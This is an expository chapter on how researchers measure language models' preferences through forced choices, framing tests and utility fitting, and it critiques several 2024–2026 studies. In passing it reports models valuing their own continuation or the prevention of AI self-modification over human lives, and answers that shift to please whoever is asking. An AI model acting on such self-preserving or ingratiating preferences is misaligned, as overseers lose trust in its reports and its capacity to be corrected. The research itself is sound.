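Before fitting a probe to a language model's preferences, researchers have to measure those preferences some other way, and most use forced choices. The tester describes two outcomes in words and makes the model pick one. The outcomes can be anything from the gift of a parrot to a change in the law, because nobody has to make them happen. But the model has only the descriptions to go on, so the results depend heavily on their wording.

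A typical measurement goes like this:

1. Write the outcomes as short statements, similar in style and length.
2. Pair them. If there are too many pairs to ask about, choose a sample.
3. Ask which outcome the model would prefer, and tell it to answer only "A" or "B".
4. Ask again with the two outcomes in each other's places. This is counterbalancing.
5. Repeat both versions several times in fresh conversations, because models choose their words partly at random.
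6. Fit a utility to each outcome using some of the pairs, and check whether the utilities predict the others.

### From answers to utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used this procedure on 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". That makes 124,750 possible pairs, so they wrote software that picked each next pair by how informative the answer was likely to be.

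To turn the answers into utilities, they used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of outcome i as a fresh draw, on each occasion, from a normal distribution with mean μ_i and variance σ_i². The agent picks whichever outcome has the higher draw. If the draws are independent, then

P(i over j) = Φ((μ_i − μ_j) / √(σ_i² + σ_j²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

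Suppose a parrot has a mean utility of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and a houseplant has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The square root of the summed variances is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the language model should choose the parrot with probability Φ(0.6), or 73 per cent. If both standard deviations were half as large, the same gap in means would give Φ(1.2), or 88 per cent. The logistic model used for the maze objects has no term for these standard deviations.

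The extra term, σ, lets the fit allow for outcomes that the model judges erratically, but it doesn't show why. An outcome can get a large σ because the model's evaluation of it varies, because the description is ambiguous, or because the model mostly answers by position when that outcome comes up. As with reward scores, the zero of the utility scale is arbitrary. The unit is also arbitrary, because doubling every mean and standard deviation changes no prediction. A utility of 2 in one language model therefore can't be compared directly with a utility of 2 in another.

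### The claim that models have coherent values

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, made more decisive choices and fewer cyclic ones, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately. For the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle. If each choice between a pair were a coin toss, 25 per cent would, because two of the eight possible patterns of choice among three options are cycles.

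Mazeika and colleagues also found that in larger models, the utility of a gamble came closer to the average utility of its possible results, weighted by probability. The models valued intermediate situations according to what they were likely to lead to, and this pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models gave their highest-utility answer more than 60 per cent of the time. The researchers also tested how much the fitted utilities depended on the settings of the fitting method. They conclude that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense".

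There is good evidence that the choices are ordered, but it is less informative about framing because the fit treats every description as a separate outcome. If a tester listed both "200 of 600 people are saved" and "400 of 600 people die", the fit would give them separate utilities. A model could rank the first far above the second and still appear coherent, with no cycles in its choices. The easiest way to detect this is to include some outcomes twice, in different words, and compare the two utilities. The tester can then compare the gap between them with ordinary gaps between different outcomes.

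Even a modest gap in utilities matters when testers use them to calculate other quantities. To compare the value a model puts on lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve U(N) = a ln N + b for N lives in each country and found the numbers of lives that had equal utility. For GPT-4o, roughly ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life. They add that the same model may deny this preference when asked directly. If the two curves have the same slope a, a ratio of ten corresponds to a difference in b of about 2.3a, because ln 10 is about 2.3. If a change of wording shifted one country's b by 0.7a, the ratio would roughly double or halve.

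### When the first option usually wins

Language models often favour an option because of its position. If a model picks whichever outcome comes first 90 per cent of the time, it picks outcome x in 90 per cent of trials when x is first and in 10 per cent when x is second. The average across the two orders is 50 per cent, which is what an indifferent model would give.

The order of the options can also hide a real preference. The table adds two models that both prefer x at odds of e to 1. One of them also leans towards the first option, as strongly as the model above.

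| Model | Picks x when x is first | Picks x when x is second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Leans towards the first option | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Prefers x | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Prefers x and leans towards the first option | 96% | 23% | 60% |

The last two models value x equally, but the averages make one of them look almost indifferent. Averaging the log odds instead fixes this. In the last row, the log odds are 3.2 and −1.2, and their mean is 1.0, which corresponds to the correct 73 per cent. This correction assumes that the effects of preference and position add on the log-odds scale. It fails if the model always picks the first option, and more repetitions won't help. The tester then has to read the model's probabilities for "A" and "B" directly or find a prompt with a weaker position effect.

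Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair of outcomes in both orders and pooled the counts. This is fair to both outcomes, but it makes one of their findings ambiguous. Small models may have looked less decisive because they had weaker preferences, or because they were more influenced by which outcome came first. To let readers tell the difference, a tester should report, along with the average, the choice rate and number of trials for each order, and the share of pairs in which the majority choice changed with the order.

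#### Separating three influences

In the usual prompt, the first option is also labelled A. Swapping the outcomes cancels both a bias toward the first position and a bias toward the letter A, but doesn't distinguish between them. To do that, the tester also has to swap the letters, which makes four versions of each question.

In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, Fitch (2026) used a four-way design of this kind on Gemma 4-e4b, a small model from Google. Each prompt contained two documents that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall". In the main comparison, Fitch presented one document as an older official guideline and the other as a recent team update. Fitch measured e, the logarithm of the odds that the model would answer "Waterfall".

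The numbers below are invented to illustrate the method. The model has a preference of 0.5 for the word "Waterfall", 1.0 for the newer document and 0.3 for whichever option comes first.

| First document | Second document | Sum | e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old: Agile | New: Waterfall | 0.5 + 1.0 − 0.3 | 1.2 |
| New: Waterfall | Old: Agile | 0.5 + 1.0 + 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Old: Waterfall | New: Agile | 0.5 − 1.0 + 0.3 | −0.2 |
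| New: Agile | Old: Waterfall | 0.5 − 1.0 − 0.3 | −0.8 |

A tester who swapped only the order would run the first two rows and get an average of 1.5, which combines the preferences for the newer document and for the word. The last two rows average −0.5. Half the difference between the two averages is 1.0, which is the effect of the newer document alone.

Over 13 pairs of words, Fitch found an effect of 1.054 for the source and 0.265 for the first position. Starting from an even choice, the source effect would raise the newer document's share to 74 per cent, and the position effect would raise the first document's share to 57 per cent. The position effect ranged from 0.172 to 0.884 across ten wordings of the prompt, although the disagreement between the documents stayed the same. A tester therefore can't measure position bias once and use the result to correct answers to a differently worded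 question.

The larger effect is harder to interpret because a recent update is often more reliable than an old guideline, so preferring the update may be a sensible use of evidence. Fitch also asked which document to follow, so the result provides little evidence about preferences between outcomes.

### Changing the description

After controlling for the order of the options, the tester can change the wording. Some answers will change even if the wording has no effect. If a model picks A 80 per cent of the time, two answers to an identical prompt will differ 32 per cent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Taking the majority of several answers reduces this variation but doesn't eliminate it.

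In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) rewrote moral, medical, legal and family dilemmas in ways meant to preserve the facts, and gave them to three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. The majority answer changed in 28.6 per cent of cases on average. Plain paraphrases with no intended slant, which serve as a baseline, changed about 18 per cent of answers, and more vivid descriptions changed answers no more often than that. Descriptions coloured by a particular value changed between 36 and 47 per cent, depending on the model.

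Even that larger effect is open to dispute. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" became "a contested idea raising an open debate". The second description omits that the ideology is harmful, so a model that changes its answer may be responding to the different information rather than to the framing.

#### Should and should not

Elkins and Chun (2026) argue in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* that different answers to two loose paraphrases prove little, because a reader might reasonably take them to mean different things. They preferred negation, where the logical relation is known. For example, anyone who agrees that a man should rob a store must disagree that he should not. They gave 16 models 14 dilemmas in both affirmative and negated forms, asking each time for "agree" or "disagree".

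The four smallest models agreed with "should" 24 per cent of the time and with "should not" 23 per cent. Elkins and Chun counted disagreement with "should not" as support for the action, so on their scale support rose from 24 per cent with "should" to 77 per cent with "should not". The same change in wording raised support from 25 to 34 per cent in eight American commercial models and lowered it from 37 to 21 per cent in four Chinese ones.

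The small models' answers look more like a habit of answering "disagree" than a change of moral view, which is the same kind of problem as a habit of choosing the first option. The prompt also did not specify what the model was agreeing or disagreeing with, so a model shown "He should not rob the store" might answer "disagree" because it disapproves of robbery. Human coders read 198 of the responses and found that 39 of the 102 scored as support did not support the action. In 25 of those 39, the model's reasoning opposed it. By the coders' standard, support across all models was 34 per cent for "should" and 26 per cent for "should not". Under the two-answer scoring, weighted by the number of models, support was about 28 per cent for "should" and 42 per cent for "should not". The coded sample is small, but the scoring method may have reversed the direction of the effect.

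Negation is also an imperfect test, because someone can reject both "he should" and "he should not" if the action is allowed but optional. Elkins and Chun acknowledge this, and their coders found only one such response.

#### A vote on who survives

Wang and Zhang (2026) report the largest effect in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*. They gave 82 models from 11 families two versions of a vote, 20 times each. In the first version, whoever chooses A survives, and whoever chooses B dies if fewer than half of the voters choose B. In the second, those who choose B die if more than half choose A, and everyone survives if more than half choose B. The share choosing B was 4.3 per cent in the first version and 68.8 per cent in the second.

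Wang and Zhang call the two versions logically equivalent and include a table to prove it, but the table contains facts that are missing from the prompts. The first prompt omits that B-voters survive if B wins. The second omits that A-voters survive if A wins, and it doesn't specify what happens in a tie. A reader can guess most of the missing facts, but under the first prompt anyone who picks A is guaranteed to be safe, while under the second everyone is guaranteed to be safe only if B wins.

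A vote is also difficult to interpret because whether B is a good choice depends on how other people vote. A model told that everyone survives if a majority chooses B has some reason to expect others to choose it, especially if it assumes that they read the same words. The new wording could change the model's vote by changing that expectation, without changing its concern for its own survival or other people's. The 64.5-point shift is therefore good evidence that prompts matter, but it does not reliably show how large a framing effect in the strict sense can be.

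#### Gains, losses and information cards

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, used a design closer to the original disease problem. Their four scenarios concerned an outbreak, a reserve fund, storm damage and a wildfire, each with 600 units at stake. The model could keep a third of the units for certain or gamble on keeping all or none. Each scenario had two versions, one describing what would be kept and the other what would be lost, with the safe option placed at random. Before choosing, a model could open none, two, three or four of seven cards with more details about the options.

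The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the safe option when the scenario was about gains.

| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

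All six models showed the human pattern when they had no cards, and most gaps were larger than the 50 points in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. The cards usually reduced the gap, but most of the details they added counted against the gamble. With gain wording, the models already chose the safe option nearly every time, so more reasons to choose it could only affect the loss version. The gap would then shrink even if the models were just as sensitive to wording. The prompt also changed from one step to two when cards became available. Cards that favoured neither option would make a better test.

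For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the gap that remained with cards came from the outbreak scenario. Without it, their gaps were between 0 and 3 points. The outbreak scenario is the closest to the textbook problem, and it has a familiar flaw because one version mentions only the people saved and the other only the deaths. The models might have been reacting to that difference or to a problem that appeared in their training data.

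Small wording changes that kept the gain or loss frame also affected the gap. With no cards, it varied between paraphrases by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. A test using only one version of one scenario could therefore have made the same model look either strongly or only slightly affected by framing.

### Why the effects differ in size

The effect of wording depends partly on how much a model reasons before it chooses. Chandramouli and Gernand tested only direct answers and turned off Gemini's reasoning step. They cite Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), who compared 20 models on risky choices and found that the conversational models were sensitive to gain and loss wording, while the reasoning models, in the settings tested, were not. In Wang and Zhang's vote, the share choosing B rose from 5.4 to 81.1 per cent without visible reasoning and from 0.3 to 25.4 per cent with it. Elkins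 and Chun measured sensitivity across four wordings on an index where 0 means that the wording made no difference. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 scored 0.20, compared with 0.47 for the ordinary version.

Reasoning probably helps most when two descriptions present the same choice, because a model can work out that 200 survivors means 400 deaths. Reasoning can't supply facts that the tester left out, which might be why Wang and Zhang's prompts still produced a 25-point shift. The models that reasoned were also not the same as those that didn't, so other differences between them may have affected the results. A reasoning model may also give consistent answers to the disease problem because the famous example was in its training data, so tests of these models need unfamiliar scenarios.

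The choice of scale accounts for some of the rest. Suppose a change of wording lowers the log-odds of a safe choice by 2.1. A model that chose the safe option 50 per cent of the time would fall to 11 per cent, a gap of 39 points, while one that started at 99 per cent would fall only to 92, a gap of 7. Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap fell from 27 points with no cards to 7 with four, but in a regression over all the versions, the estimated effect of loss wording was about −2.1 in both conditions. On that measure, the cards hadn't made the model any less sensitive to wording. A tester should therefore report the choice rate under each wording as well as the gap, so that readers can see how far the rate could have moved.

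### Raising the cost until the choice changes

A single forced choice shows which of two options a model picks, but not how strongly it prefers that option. A tester can estimate the strength with a ramp, keeping one option fixed and increasing what the model gives up by choosing it, step by step, until the choice changes. Mazeika and colleagues did this with money, offering a choice between $1,000 now and amounts from $500 to $30,000 after a delay.

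Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, adapted the method from research on animals, where a willingness to bear cold for better food counts as some evidence of feeling. They asked nine language models to pick 1, 2 or 3, with the number picked as their score, and to aim for as many points as possible. They also told the models that picking 3 would bring "a momentary feeling of pain". One version gave the pain's intensity as a number from 1 to 10, on a scale where 0 meant no pain and 10 the worst imaginable. The other used eight verbal labels, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". They asked each question 50 times. In a control with no pain, every model picked 3 every time.

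The switch point was estimated by fitting a logistic curve to the model's choices, with intercept β₀ and slope β₁ per step of intensity. It is the intensity at which the probability of taking the points is 50 per cent, which equals −β₀/β₁. With β₀ = 6 and β₁ = −1.5, for example, the switch point is 4, and the model takes the points 82 per cent of the time at intensity 3 and 18 per cent at intensity 5.

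The results differed depending on whether the pain was stated in numbers or in words. GPT-4o mostly took the points when the number was low and mostly gave them up when it was high, but it did not switch in this way when the pain was stated in words. LLaMA 3.1-405b became less likely to take the points as the number rose, but it took them at every verbal intensity, including "excruciating". Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched from taking the points to giving them up on both scales.

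Keeling and colleagues decline to compare switch points across the two scales, since the scales have different numbers of steps and nobody knows whether "very intense" means 7 or 9. LLaMA's results on the two scales still disagree, because if it ranked the words in their normal order, the strongest should have had at least some of the effect of a high number. But the models may not have ranked them that way. Command R+ gave up points to avoid "extremely intense" pain but took them again when the pain was "excruciating", which suggests that it didn't treat the last label as the worst. A tester could check by asking each model to place the labels on the 0-to-10 scale before running the game, and then comparing its choices at matching intensities.

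The instruction to maximise points also makes the choices harder to interpret. A model that takes 3 despite severe pain may be indifferent to the pain, or it may be obeying the user. The model answers with the number of points it chooses, so the tester can't swap the options to check for a bias towards the digit 3. Using letters for the answers and varying which letter earns the most points would solve that problem. These changes wouldn't show that a model feels anything, and Keeling and colleagues don't claim that their results do.

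### When the model refuses

Models sometimes refuse to make a forced choice. In the worded version of the pain game, Claude 3 Opus refused to play 2 per cent of the time for "intense" pain, 14 per cent for "very intense" pain and over three-quarters of the time for "extremely intense" pain, but less than a tenth of the time for "excruciating" pain. Answers lost this way are missing not at random, which means that the chance of losing an answer depends on what the answer would have been. If a model refuses the questions it is most averse to, dropping the refusals leaves a sample of the mildest cases.

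Counting refusals as answers can be worse. Keeling and colleagues ran a second game in which picking 2 brought pleasure instead of pain, and they grouped refusals with the choices that gave up points. Claude 3 Opus refused 39 of 50 times for "intense" pleasure, 48 times for "very intense" and all 50 times for "extremely intense". It mentioned addictive substances or behaviours in some refusals. These refusals appear in the fitted curve as a growing willingness to sacrifice points for pleasure, even though the model never chose the pleasure at "extremely intense".

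Reporting a range is more honest than using either method. In Wang and Zhang's vote, the models gave no usable answer in 98 of 1,640 trials with the first prompt and 166 of 1,640 with the second. Depending on how those trials would have gone, votes for B rose by between 58.5 and 74.6 points, so refusals can't account for the overall result. Refusals matter more within model families. When the 14 Claude models answered, they always voted for A with the first prompt and B with the second, a rise of 100 points. Wang and Zhang report a rise of 71 points because they counted refusals as votes other than B.

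When refusals are common, a tester can treat refusing as an option with its own score, as Brown and Young did with mazes in which the robot reached neither object. This works only if someone records refusals correctly, and many testers now leave that job to another language model. Elkins and Chun tested GPT-4o-mini as a judge of whether each response supported the action, opposed it, called it optional, was undecided or refused to answer. It agreed with the human coders 81 per cent of the time but never used the categories for undecided answers and refusals.

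## Repeating the measurement in other contexts, by other methods and in conduct

Swapping the options and rewording the question show whether a preference stays the same under small changes to a prompt. A preference could pass all of these tests and still appear only when someone asks a standalone question with two possible answers, which is not how most people use a language model. A tester can also put the question inside another task, measure the same preference by another method, and observe what the model does when it can act on the preference.

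### The same question inside another task

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five language models the same forced choices in different writing tasks, which they call deployment contexts. In four versions of the prompt, they first told the model that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. After the options, they told it to reason within that context before answering A or B. The fifth, neutral version contained only the question.

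In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, including "vibes" and life expectancy. In the other, they chose between 50 outcomes like those Mazeika and colleagues used, including deaths averted in seven regions, sums of money, animals saved and the AI's own shutdown. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, repeated each question 10 or 20 times, and collected over 1.2 million choices.

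The broad ranking of the 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between two contexts. Yet on average 60.8 per cent of a model's outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. Both can be true because a typical item can still move about four places when the correlation over 50 items is 0.96. A model can rank a cure for Alzheimer's above a gift of $100 in every context and still reorder the regions whose inhabitants it would save. Five contexts also make ten pairs, and an outcome counts towards the 60.8 per cent if its rank changes significantly in just one of them. Of all the separate comparisons, 21.9 per cent were significant, and the average move was 2.5 places.

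Small shifts in ranking matter most for outcomes that people want to compare. Rankings of human lives, animals and the model's own continuation shifted more than rankings of world events. For six of the seven regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions in the vlog script and for none in the other three contexts. The neutral prompt was one of those three, so a tester who used only that prompt would have reported that the model never ranks itself above a human life.

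To check whether ordinary prompt variation could explain the results, Trhlik and colleagues repeated the country comparisons on Llama-3.3-70B with paraphrased questions, and again at different temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Changing the context produced a significant difference in 37 per cent of tests, paraphrasing in 10 per cent and changing the temperature in 5 per cent. The significance threshold was also 5 per cent, so the temperature result is what chance alone would produce. They chose Llama because it was the most context-sensitive of the open models, which slightly exaggerates the effect of context relative to the other two changes, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

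However, counting significant results is a poor way to compare models. By that count, the small Llama-3.1-8B seemed the least sensitive to context, with 12 per cent of its utility comparisons significant against 17 per cent for the larger Llama. But its outcomes moved 2.7 places on average, compared with 1.5 for the larger model. The small model probably answered less consistently, which makes any shift harder to distinguish from noise.

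#### Exchange rates

Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero in every context so that they could use the ratio of two outcomes' utilities as an exchange rate. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Between two random contexts, the rate typically differed by a factor of about 1.55. When they priced outcomes in money, the rate for a human life varied by a factor of 1.89 at the median.

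These ratios are more fragile than the choices behind them. Suppose A has a utility of 2 and B has a utility of 1, so the exchange rate is 2. If another context lowers both by 0.5 relative to "no change", the utilities become 1.5 and 0.5 and the rate rises to 3, even though the model would choose A over B exactly as often. Outcomes with utilities near zero produce enormous ratios, which is probably why the rate shifted more than 38-fold for one pair in twenty. The baseline tests with paraphrases and temperatures covered only countries, so they don't show how far rewording alone would have moved the rates. Still, it is fair to conclude that nobody should assume an exchange rate measured in one setting holds in another.

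#### The bare question is a context too

The neutral prompt was an outlier rather than close to an average of the others. Outcomes moved by an average of 2.7 places across its four comparisons with the other contexts. The average was 3.0 for Reddit and 2.3 each for news, school and vlog. The models' reasoning under the neutral prompt read like a formal essay and contained more hedging than in any other context.

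The country rankings show how this can affect a published finding. An earlier audit by Kerche and colleagues reported that GPT-4o-mini favours the Global North, roughly the richer and more industrialised countries, and described this as a built-in feature of such systems. In the new experiment, every model leaned further towards the Global North than its own average under the neutral prompt, and further towards the Global South in the vlog script. On the subjective traits, three of the five models favoured the Global South overall. An audit that asks only bare questions therefore measures each model near the Global North end of its range.

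#### Writing what a Reddit post would say

Perhaps none of these models changed its preferences. A model that has to write a Reddit post may pick the answer such a post would give, even if it prefers another. This is most likely with the vlog script, because the model has to speak in the first person as the user. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't distinguish a change in the model's preferences from a change in what it infers the user expects. They reply that measured preferences depend on context whatever the cause.

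That reply is enough for predicting what a model will write on Reddit, but not for studying its welfare or learning which goals it would pursue if left alone. If the choice only determines what the post says, choosing A for a Reddit post and choosing A for a news article are different acts, and the shift is not a framing effect in the strict sense. A tester could check this by asking the model, in a separate conversation, which answer a typical Reddit post would give. If those predictions track the shift, the model was probably writing in character. The tester could also tell the model that its choice will take effect and will not appear in the post, and see how much of the shift remains.

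### Who is asking

A developer can vary the person behind the question as well as the task, as Anthropic did in tests reported in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The testers asked the model to choose between two situations. In one, Anthropic adopts a change that the model had earlier suggested for its own welfare. In the other, the model gives a user minor help, such as saving them a few hours of work.

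Mythos Preview chose the welfare change 59 per cent of the time when asked a plain question. The rate was much higher when the prompt opened by saying that the question came from Anthropic's model welfare team, and also when it added a note that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare. The card is inconsistent about which of these two versions produced 83 per cent and which produced 91. Most likely the welfare team version produced 83 and the note 91, since the other models' rates rose in that order. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 47 per cent with the plain question to 80 with the welfare team version and 90 with the note, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 40 to 45 to 57.

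Anthropic also measured consistency by asking each question 30 times with different wordings and option orders. Mythos Preview departed from its own majority answer only 8 per cent of the time. Yet a single sentence about who was asking moved its preference by more than 20 points, an instability that the 8 per cent figure alone would not reveal. The three models kept the same order under every version of the question, so the comparison between models held up better than any of the rates, although Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 were sometimes only one to three points apart.

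The extra sentences favor one answer. A question from a welfare team is more likely to lead to a real change, which might be a reason to answer differently, and the note about training strongly implies which way the model's answers have been wrong. A model that adjusts its answers to please the person asking would shift in the same direction. To separate these explanations, a tester could add the opposite note, that training may lead models to exaggerate their own welfare, and check whether the rate falls as far as it had risen.

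In a separate test with 3,600 tasks, Anthropic let the model pick which of two tasks to do and then reworded the question. Correlations between the rankings were 0.73 to 0.89 for a casual rewording, a version in which other agents would do the leftover tasks, and questions about which task seemed most enjoyable or engaging. When Anthropic asked for the most helpful task, the correlation with the model's ordinary preferences was only 0.48. Anthropic concludes that the model's preferences differ from its judgments of what is most helpful. That seems right, so the low figure is a poor example of a framing effect, because the new wording asked a different question.

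### Five instruments for the same outcomes

Repeating a measurement in other contexts does not vary the method. Mazeika and colleagues found language models' preferences coherent, while Mikaelson and colleagues mostly did not. The studies used different models, outcomes and instruments, so we cannot tell which difference explains the disagreement.

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, kept the models and outcomes fixed and varied the instrument. The 15 outcomes all bear on the welfare of the model, such as shutdown, deletion of its weights, human oversight, criticism and memory across conversations. Eight models faced every outcome through five instruments:

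- a forced choice between two outcomes
- a ramp with intensities given in numbers
- a ramp with intensities given in words
- a direct request for an exchange rate
- a request that the model predict a choice it was about to make

Each measurement was run five times. The results matter beyond research because Anthropic promised in November 2025 to question every model before retiring it and to publish the answers.

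#### Splitting the variation

Hung analysed the scores with generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1970s for psychological tests. It treats a score as one draw from all the measurements a tester might have made, and estimates how much of the variation comes from each source. If every model looks averse to shutdown on every instrument, that adds to the variance for the outcome. If GPT looks more averse than the other models on every instrument, that is an interaction between model and outcome. If ramps make every model look relaxed about shutdown, that is an interaction between instrument and outcome. If GPT looks averse in a forced choice but relaxed on a ramp, while Gemini shows the reverse, that is an interaction among all three factors.

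| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.1883 |
| Model × outcome | 0.0279 |
| Instrument × outcome | 0.3124 |
| Model × instrument × outcome | 0.1963 |
| Differences between repeats | 0.3279 |

Hung's main figure concerns what distinguishes one model's preferences from another's. It is the share of that variation which changes with the instrument:

0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279) = 0.876

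So about seven-eighths of the apparent difference between models depends on how the tester measured it. The reliability of a model's distinctive profile, averaged over five instruments and five repeats of each, is

0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.348

where 1 would mean that a new set of instruments and repeats would reproduce the profile exactly. With one instrument and one repeat, the figure is 0.051. Doubling the repeats raises 0.348 only to 0.378, because repeats reduce just the last term. Doubling the instruments raises it to 0.516. To reach 0.80, the usual standard for decisions about an individual case, a tester would need about 38 instruments.

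Noise alone can make results differ between instruments, so Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which each model had one fixed set of preferences underlying its results on all five instruments. The share should have been zero in these simulations, but it averaged 0.278 and was below 0.365, the null floor, in 95 per cent of them. The highest simulated value was 0.442, so random error alone cannot account for 0.876, although part of that figure is noise rather than a real effect of the instruments.

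#### Differences between models and a model's own ranking

Hung concludes that saying a model prefers one outcome to another is not very informative without naming the instrument used to measure the preference. The 87.6 per cent is not quite the right figure to support this conclusion, because it leaves out everything the models have in common. If all the models prefer free time to criticism, each of them has that preference, even though it doesn't distinguish them from one another.

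For one model's own ranking of the 15 outcomes, the stable part is 0.1883 + 0.0279 = 0.2162, and the part that changes with the instrument is 0.3124 + 0.1963 = 0.5087, or 70 per cent of the two combined. The same reliability formula, with these sums in place of the smaller terms, gives a reliability of 0.65 for five instruments and five repeats. Raising it to 0.80 would take about 11 instruments, which is still far more than anyone uses, but a model's own preferences are much easier to measure reliably than the differences between its preferences and those of other models.

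Instruments of the same kind gave similar results. Averaged over models, the forced choice and the prediction of that choice produced almost identical rankings of the outcomes (correlation 0.99), and the two ramps correlated at 0.86. The forced choice and the number ramp were almost uncorrelated (0.01). Using two instruments of the same kind therefore gives little protection against framing effects. The count of 38 is also hard to apply, since 38 variations on the forced choice would mostly repeat one another.

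#### The outcome that held up

Reliability varied widely across individual outcomes. The estimate was 0.894 for human oversight, 0.769 for criticism and 0.746 for the properties of a successor model. It was zero for weight deletion, reduced computing power, leaving a distressing conversation and memory across conversations.

A high value means that the instruments ranked the models similarly by how highly they rated oversight, not that the models like being overseen. A zero doesn't show indifference either, since five models that all minded deletion equally would leave no differences to rank. That explanation doesn't fit weight deletion well, because the models did differ on it, but each instrument put them in a different order. These gaps are awkward in practice because some Claude models can already end abusive conversations, and Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of the models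 it retires.

#### How much weight the study can bear

Hung worked alone during a research sprint in August 2026 and collected all the answers in 102 minutes. The calculation requires a score in every cell, so the result covers only five of the eight models and excludes Hermes, Llama and Claude. Claude, whose developer has emphasised welfare assessments the most, refused 18 per cent of the questions and gave a usable answer to only 63 per cent.

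The word ramp may also contain a mistake. Hung had to write the wording for its favourable end, and both negative correlations between instruments involve that ramp, including one of −0.29 with the forced choice. A reversed scale would produce the same pattern. Such an error would inflate the main figure, but leaving out any one instrument gives values between 0.813 and 0.934, so the figure doesn't depend on that ramp.

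Standardisation may also distort the result. The instruments use different units, so Hung rescaled the scores for each model and instrument to the same spread. Gemini answered exactly zero to the exchange-rate question 96 per cent of the time, so rescaling makes its few other answers count as much as a full set of preferences from another model. The figure still stays above 0.78 whichever single model or instrument Hung leaves out. The general finding is probably right, but a larger study needs to replicate the exact value and the count of 38 before anyone relies on them.

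### Offering the preferred outcome as a prize

All five of these instruments rely on the model's answers. Hung also planned a behavioural task but did not build it in time. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which economists infer from what people do, and the two often differ in people. Comparing them in a language model requires a task that doesn't ask about the preference but in which the preference could affect what the model does.

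Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, used the quality of a model's writing as a measure of conduct. They first fitted utilities to the forced choices of seven models in four areas: policies, and lives saved, grouped by religion, by nationality and by animal species. In held-out pairs, the utilities predicted the outcome a model chose more often with an average accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889, so by the usual standard these models had clear preferences.

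The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. Each model did the same task twice, once with an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once with one from the bottom third. Three language models judged which piece was better without seeing the outcomes, and they read each pair in both orders.

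| What changed in the prompt | Compared with | Win rate | Cells with a clear gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize the model ranks high | Prize it ranks low | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Strong urging to do well | No urging | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |
| Harmful prize | No prize | 40.5% | – |

The pooled win rate of 51.2 per cent has a confidence interval from 48.7 to 53.6, so the preferred prize made little or no difference. This result is more convincing than the lack of a gain in any single cell (one model on one task). Each cell has about 300 comparisons, and after correction for 28 tests its win rate would have to reach roughly 59 per cent to count as a gain, so small effects could easily go unnoticed.

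Zhou and Ackerman ruled out several mundane explanations. Urging the models to do well improved their work, so they were able to write better and the judges could tell the difference. Offering a prize the model ranked high produced no better work than the ordinary prompt, which urging had improved on, so the models weren't already doing their best in both conditions. Wider gaps in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason first on the essay task. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with no prize.

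They conclude that these preferences don't act as incentives, and suggest that a worrying preference in a forced choice is therefore not necessarily a safety problem. The first claim is well supported for these tasks, but the second needs more care because writing quality is a narrow kind of conduct. Developers generally want a model to translate equally well whoever benefits, and training may have taught models not to let the stakes affect their work. A human translator who cares more about one country than another might also do the same job for both. The models may also not have believed in the sponsor.

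The urging is also an uncertain benchmark. It added 17 words to the average essay and 66 to the average failure report, and the models may simply have taken it as a request for longer, more elaborate text. In that case, its effect shows only that they follow instructions. The harmful prizes are more informative. They made the work worse, so the models took in what success would lead to and let it affect what they wrote. Except perhaps for some policies, none of the ordinary prizes was something a model would want to prevent, so the experiment leaves open whether models would put less effort into outcomes they strongly oppose.

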